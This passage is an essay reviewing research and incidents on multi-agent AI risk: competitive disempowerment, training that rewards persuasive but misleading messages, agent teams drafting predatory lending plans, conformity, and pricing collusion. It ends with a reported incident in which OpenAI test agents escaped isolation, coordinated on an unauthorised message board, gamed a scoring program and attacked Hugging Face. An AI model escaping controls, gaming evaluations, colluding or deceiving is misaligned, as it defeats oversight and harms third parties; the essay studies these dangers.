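An experiment by Vallinder and Hughes shows that selection affects some models differently from others. Populations of language models played a repeated game in which each agent could help others at its own expense, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time throughout. GPT-4 agents started at around 70 per cent and then declined, while Gemini agents were often below 60 per cent. These were 2024 models playing a simple game, so the ranking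 may not apply to current ones. But the Claude result shows that selection for success does not always eliminate cooperation quickly.

### Processes that continue whoever runs them

Andrew Critch argues that it can be a mistake to look for the agent responsible for a failure. His 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to continue no matter which agents carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

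Critch's main story concerns a "production web" of automated companies:

1. Companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that do not adopt it fall behind.
2. The most automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in materials, construction and power, until they need nothing from companies outside the web.
3. Software and robots replace their human workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Customers get cheap goods, so it is hard to show a court that anyone has suffered harm.
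4. Regulators lose track of what the companies are doing. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, they depend on them too much to shut them down.
5. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and the machines do not.

In another version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate instead of being bypassed, and countries that regulate strictly either relax their rules or lose influence. All the versions end the same way because competitive pressure to produce keeps removing whatever is slow, including people. Critch therefore thinks aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not be enough. He recommends giving agents strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure.

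Christiano has questioned why an aligned company would follow this path. It could automate fully, trade with the other companies and produce as efficiently as any of them, and its profits would still belong to its shareholders. If the shareholders wanted breathable air, it is not obvious why the company would use its resources to destroy it.

This objection is strong if each company's actions mainly affect its own shareholders, but weaker when the damage spreads to other people. If a factory earns its owners 1 million by causing 100 million of damage to air that everyone breathes, owners who make up a ten-thousandth of the population might bear only 10,000 of that damage. An AI that faithfully pursued their financial interests would keep polluting. The owners would be better off if every factory stopped, but each group of owners would gain by keeping its own factory running.

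*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) gives a less extreme example. In this hypothetical case, three AI booking services make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and pricing systems raise prices because demand looks high. Each system does what its designers specified, yet hundreds of people cannot get a meal while restaurants listed as full have empty tables. As a real case, the paper cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than competitive prices without communicating with each other.

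### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves slowly and no AI plots against them. People influence the economy, culture and the state partly through deliberate choices, such as votes and purchases, and partly because these institutions need human work and cooperation. If AIs can replace people in nearly every role, both kinds of influence weaken.

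In the economy, for example, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to labour. Companies serve ordinary people largely because those people earn money to spend. If AIs did the work, that income would go elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to replace workers with AI, and they add that governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. Students and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which would speed up the replacement.

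Culture has also depended on people, so an ideology that killed its followers would usually disappear with them. But AIs could keep spreading an ideology that was deadly to humans. Likewise, a state that gets its revenue from taxing AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today but control a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to obtain necessities because AIs outbid them for land and energy. The researchers doubt that people could easily stop disempowerment once it had begun, because companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

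This differs from Hendrycks's account because the AIs don't have to evolve selfish traits. It also goes further than Critch's story about companies, because the institutions that might restrain the companies are also losing their need for people.

Oil states provide a partial test of the argument about government. Some governments that live off oil revenue, such as Saudi Arabia's, give their citizens little political power. But Norway was already a well-established democracy when it discovered its first major oil field in 1969, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue in a public fund. Good institutions can survive when a state gains a large income that does not depend on taxing wages. However, Norway still needs people to run its hospitals, police and army, so its example does not show what would happen if a state no longer needed people for such work.

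*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI will progress without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could, for example, provoke a political backlash or leave companies with too few customers to pay for new data centres. An interruption would not remove the competitive pressure, but it could give people time to change the rules while they still had influence.

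Another objection draws on a 2025 talk by Joe Carlsmith, who distinguished between who does the work and whose values the work serves. Parents who can't fight can still keep their children safe by hiring a security guard. Similarly, people might be useless as workers and still have AIs that earn money, negotiate and fight on their behalf. Carlsmith is confident that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, but he does not think this means human values will be uncompetitive too.

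Kulveit and colleagues need to show why people with loyal AIs would still lose control. Their answer is plausible for people who own nothing and whose governments no longer need them, but less convincing for people who own productive assets and can rely on the AIs that manage them.

### Whether good values can compete

Carlsmith mainly asked whether good values would survive competition even if everyone could build AIs that did exactly what they wanted. He separated two problems that people often confuse.

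Some competition leaves every participant worse off. In an arms race, each side might prefer that both had smaller arsenals but keep building because the other does. Both would gain from an agreement to stop, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced technology will make such agreements easier.

In other competitions, the winner does not want to stop. Carlsmith imagines "locust-like" agents that value nothing except growing and consuming resources as fast as possible. Suppose an agent could use up a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted paperclips might refuse, because it could have turned the first galaxy into paperclips. A locust would accept, and it would have no interest in a treaty that required everyone to slow down. Strategy-stealing fails here because an agent that cares about something else cannot copy the locust without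 destroying what it wants to protect.

Good agents may have other disadvantages. They might refuse to lie or steal, or take longer to think about consequences. An agent that protects people also has a weakness its rivals lack, because human bodies are fragile and rivals can threaten the people it protects.

Rival AIs would resist an obvious locust for the same reason they would resist any other bid for domination. They would have less reason to resist an agent that cut its spending on people a little each year to grow slightly faster, and they might copy it instead.

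Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over this kind of competition, such as a ban on creating locust-like agents. That control also frightens him, because an authority strong enough to enforce the ban everywhere could become a tyranny or stop useful change. He also cautions against assuming that a locust world would be worthless. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and intelligence might bring consciousness, but they would still have displaced people.

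How much a difference in growth matters depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. If agents can easily defend what they have, slower-growing agents might keep the Earth safe while faster-growing ones spread elsewhere. If attack is easier, even a small difference in growth could eventually be fatal.

### Models trained to win an audience

These accounts mostly concern the future, but El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a small part of the argument on language models. They trained two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models' instructions told them to be truthful, but the training objective left truthfulness out and selected the messages that an audience preferred.

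For each task, El and Zou gave a model real source material, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. The model wrote two competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personal profiles, who each chose one. One training method taught the model to produce the message that most of the audience preferred. A second method, *text feedback*, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

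El and Zou then made each trained model compete with its original version on new material. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the messages against the sources for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback.

| Task and model | Win rate against original model | Misleading or false messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
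| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one, the source article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model wrote that it had killed 80. In another, a model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material. El and Zou also found that both models used more populist language in the election messages and encouraged unsafe behaviour more in the social media posts.

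Some of these changes are large in percentage terms but involve few cases. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189 per cent, but more than 95 per cent of the posts still passed the check. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024, while its win rate barely improved. The paper's abstract also combines some figures from different training runs. For Llama's sales pitches, it pairs a gain of 6.3 from one method with a 14 per cent rise in deception from the other.

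When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income, the models again became more persuasive. On average, misleading sales claims rose by 18 per cent and populism by 19 per cent, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect on honesty therefore depends on what the audience likes.

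A simulated audience can show which messages another language model chooses, and El and Zou have some evidence that people choose similarly. In a test with human participants, people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent), almost the same share as in the simulation. But the test covered only one model on one task, and it measured persuasion rather than how people respond after being misled.

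The simulated audience also saw only the messages, not the source material, so it could not punish invented details. Real customers who find that a watch case isn't silicone can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. El and Zou accept that real users might reduce the problem by penalising fabrication. Such penalties are more likely for a false claim about a watch case than for a false death toll in a distant city, which few readers will check.

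A monopolist that trained its model only to increase sales would reward the same false claims, so the experiment does not show that a world with many AIs would be more deceptive than a world with one. But competition makes restraint harder, because an honest seller may lose customers to a dishonest one unless a rule binds both. El and Zou came across such a rule when they tried to train an OpenAI model through the company's own service, which rejected their election task on safety grounds. They found no comparable block on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

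## What happens when today's AI agents interact

El and Zou's models competed for an audience but never dealt with each other. In other experiments, agents talk, work or trade together. These experiments can test whether agents differ and whether they correct one another, which people assume when they hope that many AIs would keep humans safe. A thousand agents with the same blind spot would protect humans not much better than one would. Different agents help only if those that notice a harmful act can get the others to stop.

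### How alike the models are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The settings encouraged variety, but the answers formed just two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver. Across many open-ended requests, the average similarity in meaning between two different models' answers ranged from about 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical.

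Shared mistakes make it harder for one model to check another. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If two models chose at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question, they would agree only a third of the time. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is right than it would be if their errors were independent. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did the more accurate models from different developers.

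*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, uses a measure that allows for accuracy, since two good models will often agree simply because both are right:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher marks to models that resemble it, which makes it less suitable for inspecting them. Their measure of similarity is 0 when two models are no more alike than their accuracy implies, and 1 when they are identical. Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree about 81 per cent of the time. If they agree 90 per cent of the time instead, their similarity is about 0.46. The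 full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each option.

Opinions are closer to values than test answers are. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) estimated how nine models leaned between the two sides of 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as universal or private healthcare. Most pairs of models had positively correlated leanings, and models from the same family were the most alike.

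None of this measures what an agent would pursue over months if it had power of its own. Agents that make the same mistakes can still have different goals. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini agents cooperated at clearly different rates, so models that write similar metaphors may still differ in how they treat each other. Similarity can also be good for people, because if a model leans towards honesty, every copy of it would too. But similarity undermines the calculations that assume each new agent adds an independent chance of noticing harm or caring about it.

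### When agents review one another's work

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of well-behaved agents behaves at least as well as one of its members, as might be expected since each can catch what another misses. The researchers gave each of 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team built from the same model. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

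In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy that had to write a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a real case in which a US federal agency took action against a company or person. One client was a bank that wanted more profit from its loans, and another wanted to sell more painkillers. Each team had managers, specialists and interns who emailed one another. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent a list of the same roles and told it to imagine a discussion among them.

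The other two tasks were to write software. One program had to pick 50 news articles to attract as many views as possible, using data in which false stories tended to attract more. The other had to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

AI graders gave each proposal two scores from 1 to 7, one for business value and one for how well it followed Claude's published constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. For the software, the researchers counted the false articles it recommended and the sepsis cases it missed.

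Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on business goals but worse on ethics. On the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. They also refused more often, and refusals earned very high ethics scores, but the gap was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters judged 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' proposals 0.38.

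The responses to the bank's request illustrate these scores. The bank pointed out that its most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of certain minority communities, who extended their loans and paid late fees. A single agent refused to target them and suggested clearer terms and help building a credit history. A team of agents proposed finding areas with household incomes below $45,000, designing loans that kept people borrowing for longer, and keeping records to defend the plan against regulators.

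Shen and colleagues trace much of the difference to how teams divided the work. An agent that only had to search the web or project the bank's income rarely considered who might get hurt. Ethical limits tended to disappear when a manager left them out of an agent's instructions, much as optimisation sacrifices an attribute that no goal includes.

Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but they had no power to stop the proposal. Other agents ignored their emails, then stopped writing to them and carried on without them. If an agent refused to take part, the rest passed their contributions to colleagues who were still willing.

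In the software teams, a coding agent had to get a colleague's approval for its work. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote a method that maximised misinformation and sent it for approval to an agent that had written a more balanced one. The second agent approved it without mentioning the conflict. In another run, one agent promised in its documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that put the most misleading articles first. As a result, 88 per cent of the team's 50 recommendations were false stories, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. The team's choices also attracted 4.1 million simulated views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. Shen and colleagues say that simple review-based remedies did not close the gap, though they give no figures for those tests.

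Other teams included some agents instructed to ignore ethics. A larger share of well-meaning agents raised a team's ethics score, but adding even a few agents that ignored ethics to a well-meaning team lowered its score. Well-meaning agents often recognised the problem but responded by adding cautious wording about compliance, which left the harmful plan in place.

The gap depended heavily on the model. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Opus 4.1 and the later Opus 4.5.

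| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

With the newer model, the gap nearly disappeared in two settings and was unchanged in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 showed gaps as large as Opus 4.1's, while the two GPT models mostly showed none. GPT-4.1 scored poorly for ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send their emails in the right format. So teams do not always behave worse than their members do alone, and better training can help a lot, but a team may still behave badly even if each agent behaves well alone.

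The agents in each team shared a model and worked for the same client. Shen and colleagues deliberately left out competing agents. A competing agent would have less reason to defer to another agent's plan, and less reason to warn anyone if the plan harmed only the bank's customers.

### Following the majority

De Marzo and colleagues studied a simpler kind of influence. They put 50 copies of one model in a group and gave each copy one of two opinions. A program then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it which opinion each of the other 49 supported, and asked it to choose one. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and gave no arguments.

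For nearly every model and topic, one formula described the chance P that an agent would choose opinion A:

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the share of the group that supports A minus the share that supports B, so it runs from −1 to 1. The term h is the model's own leaning towards A, and β is how strongly it tends to follow the majority. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, which keeps P between 0 and 1. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random.

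The next table applies the formula to two invented models. Both have a β of 2, but one leans weakly towards A (h = 0.1) and the other strongly (h = 0.4).

| Share of the group supporting A | Chance of choosing A, weak leaning | Chance of choosing A, strong leaning |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 17% |
| 30% | 23% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 83% |
| 70% | 88% | 96% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

In an evenly divided group, an agent with the weak leaning chooses A 60 per cent of the time, so support for A grows until nearly every agent holds it. But if only 10 per cent support A at the start, an agent chooses it just 6 per cent of the time, and support shrinks. A group with the weak leaning that starts with less than about 40 per cent support for A will usually drift towards B and stay there, with about 96 per cent of agents supporting B even though the model leans towards A. With the strong leaning, an agent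 chooses A 17 per cent of the time when only 10 per cent support it, so support for A recovers.

A group can get stuck in this way only if β is above 1 and the leaning, ignoring its direction, is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

where artanh is the reverse of tanh. For a β of 2, the limit is about 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. The figures for the commercial models were about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

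De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On a question about gender and biological sex, 35 of these stubborn agents turned a group of 50 Gemma agents against its usual view, and the group kept the new view after they were removed. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was much stronger, even 225 could not change the group permanently. The researchers report that in some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than a tenth of the group are enough.

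A group counts as "misaligned" here when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start. The definition doesn't depend on whether the opinion is bad for people. For example, one of the pairs was cats and dogs, and a group that leaned towards cats would count as misaligned if it settled on dogs.

The agents also saw only a list of names and opinions, and the researchers turned the models' extended reasoning off or down to a minimum. An agent might copy the majority because it has no other information. Agents that could exchange evidence or refuse to answer might behave differently.

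Even so, the experiment is a reason to be wary of relying on the number of agents for safety. When De Marzo and colleagues varied the group from 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence generally stayed the same or grew, while the models' own leanings tended to weaken. Larger groups were therefore no better at returning to the view the models preferred on their own. Conformity can also protect a good view, because a few bad agents will struggle to move a group that already holds it. The outcome depends on which view gets a majority first and how strongly the agents would prefer the better one without pressure from the group.

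Each group contained copies of only one model, so these results do not show how a mixed group would behave. Models with opposite leanings might prevent a lasting majority for either view. But the nine models mostly leaned the same way, so mixing them would provide less variety than you would expect from the number of developers.

### Sharing a lake and setting a price

When agents compete for something they all need, restraint can be in their own interest. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five language model agents fish the same lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills every month, and after a year each has caught 120 tonnes. If each tries to take 12, the fish run out in the third month, when each agent has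 caught only 32 tonnes.

In a 2024 study, most of the models tested overfished, and even the best kept the shared resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if every agent acted the same way.

Curvo and colleagues (2025) repeated the main experiments from *Cooperate or Collapse* in a reproducibility study. Larger models, such as GPT-4-turbo, could keep the lake's fish from running out with or without that prompt, while smaller ones still failed without it. The researchers also put different models in the same group and found that the more successful ones could lead the weaker ones to behave similarly. This supports the defenders, because it is direct evidence that different agents can improve one another's behaviour.

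But every agent in the simulation needed the fish, so each had a reason to protect the lake, just as rival AIs might have a reason to protect power stations. A more relevant test for human safety would add villagers who drink from the lake but cannot fish, and whose health doesn't affect any agent's catch.

AI agents with competing goals can still cooperate at the expense of outsiders, such as customers. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI sellers with competing profit goals colluded and divided markets between them without being told to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) similarly found that AI pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions substantially affected how high the prices went.

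Suppose two sellers can make a product at no cost, and its price in dollars is 120 minus the total number they sell. If each chooses the quantity that earns it the most given what the other sells, each sells 40 units at $40 and earns $1,600. If each sells only 30, the price rises to $60 and each earns $1,800. Together the sellers gain $400, but their customers lose $1,400 because they pay more and buy less.

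Either seller could earn $2,025 by selling 45 units while the other still sold 30. The arrangement therefore lasts only if each expects the other to retaliate for selling more. The threat of retaliation that restrains the two sellers also keeps prices high for buyers. Poland's neighbours avoided a war with one another in a similar way, by agreeing to divide Polish territory among themselves.

Most of these markets had very few sellers, often just two, and collusion usually gets harder as more sellers join. Outside rules can also reduce collusion. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Syrnikov and colleagues in which strict enforcement reduced it among AI sellers. In that case, the customers' protection came from whoever wrote and enforced the rules.

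### Giving a reviewer the power to stop the work

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, offers the most encouraging evidence that agents can correct one another. He built a system for writing documents from agents with fixed roles, much like the institutional roles that Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas recommend:

1. A Composer writes a draft from source material.
2. A Corroborator, which can see all the sources, checks whether they support each claim. If they do not, the draft goes back to the Composer.
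3. A Critic, which cannot see the sources, scores the argument and writing out of 100. A draft that scores below 85 goes back too.

The agents could not skip these steps, because the software controlled what each one saw and where each draft went. No draft could reach the Critic until the Corroborator had passed it, whereas agents in Shen's consultancy teams could leave an objector off the next email.

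Waites ran 474 projects with this system. The Corroborator judged that 52 per cent of the drafts it checked contained at least one unsupported claim. In the 98 projects with a full set of scores, the Critic's score rose by an average of about 25 points, or 79 per cent, between the first draft and the last.

In one project, a user asked for a summary of the themes in a literature review, but the source was only a list of search results with titles and snippets. The Composer invented some themes, and the Corroborator rejected them. The Composer's next draft pointed out the problem but didn't include a summary, and the one after that listed the papers accurately but scored 28. The Composer then said it would not invent anything and suggested four alternatives, in a draft that scored 85, just enough to pass.

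This suggests that a reviewer can help a lot if it has the evidence and the authority to send work back. But the numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the system wasn't compared with a single agent or a different set of roles. Scores had to rise in any project that started below 85 and finished successfully, because revisions continued until the draft reached that mark. The Critic also gave both the scores and the advice for improving them. The Corroborator's rejection rate of 52 per cent doesn't show how accurate it was, because rejecting drafts at random could produce about the same rate.

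Every agent came from the Claude 4.5 family, people supervised the projects throughout, and the system wrote the paper about itself under Waites's direction. He says the results are a reason to run controlled experiments but are not definitive evidence.

The system also had one owner, who chose the roles and decided what counted as a good document. Its results therefore support Drexler's proposal for AIs that people still control, but they don't extend to rival AIs with different owners.

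### What nobody has tested

Lee and colleagues say that members of a real society of AI agents would pursue their own objectives, live under common rules, make their own decisions, and interact in large numbers over a long time. They conclude that nobody has built one yet. Market experiments have competing goals but only a handful of agents. One social simulation had 10,000 agents, but their goals were cooperative. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has a large population, but outsiders cannot easily tell which posts reflect an agent's own decisions and which follow a user's instructions.

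Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues mixed several models in their debate experiment but recorded only what the models wrote. There appears to be no published study of many highly capable agents with truly different goals, in which some could harm people and others could stop them. Defenders and critics of a multipolar world disagree about that situation, so both have to argue from cases that only partly resemble it.

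### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 involved many capable agents acting outside a planned experiment on cooperation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the cybersecurity skills of several of its models when they got around the controls isolating them from the internet and then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and one internal research model was mainly responsible.

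OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to investigate. In his summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's report of the same title (2026).

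The agents had little reason to restrain one another, because they faced the same kind of test and a trick one discovered could help the rest. Greenblatt reports that they found a general way to cheat within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. They shared methods and excuses on a message board, even though their separate environments should have kept them independent.

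Some agents recognised that they were doing something their developers did not intend. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, quotes an agent from the investigation that noted the action was out of scope and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". This agent treated its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, which resembles the conformity in De Marzo's groups, but we cannot tell from one remark how many agents reasoned the same way.

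The incident is strong evidence against the idea that a large enough group of agents will restrain itself. It doesn't show whether a diverse group would, because the agents all came from one developer and one model did most of the damage. Agents from competing developers might have had a reason to expose the attack, or they might have found the same shortcut useful and joined in.

The investigation also had limits. The investigators spent six days in total at OpenAI's offices, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that the company asked them to examine only that week's events. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That is the company's own assessment, but if it is correct, an outside monitor could have flagged the activity that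 the agents failed to flag in one another.

About 500 agents did not join the attack, but some may have stayed out because they never saw the plan or had no use for it, not because they opposed it. The clearest reported case of refusal appears in a comment on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, which quotes an agent's reasoning from the investigation. The agent worked out that another was probably uploading harmful files, called this malicious and decided not to take part. Its refusal did not stop the hundreds of agents that took part.
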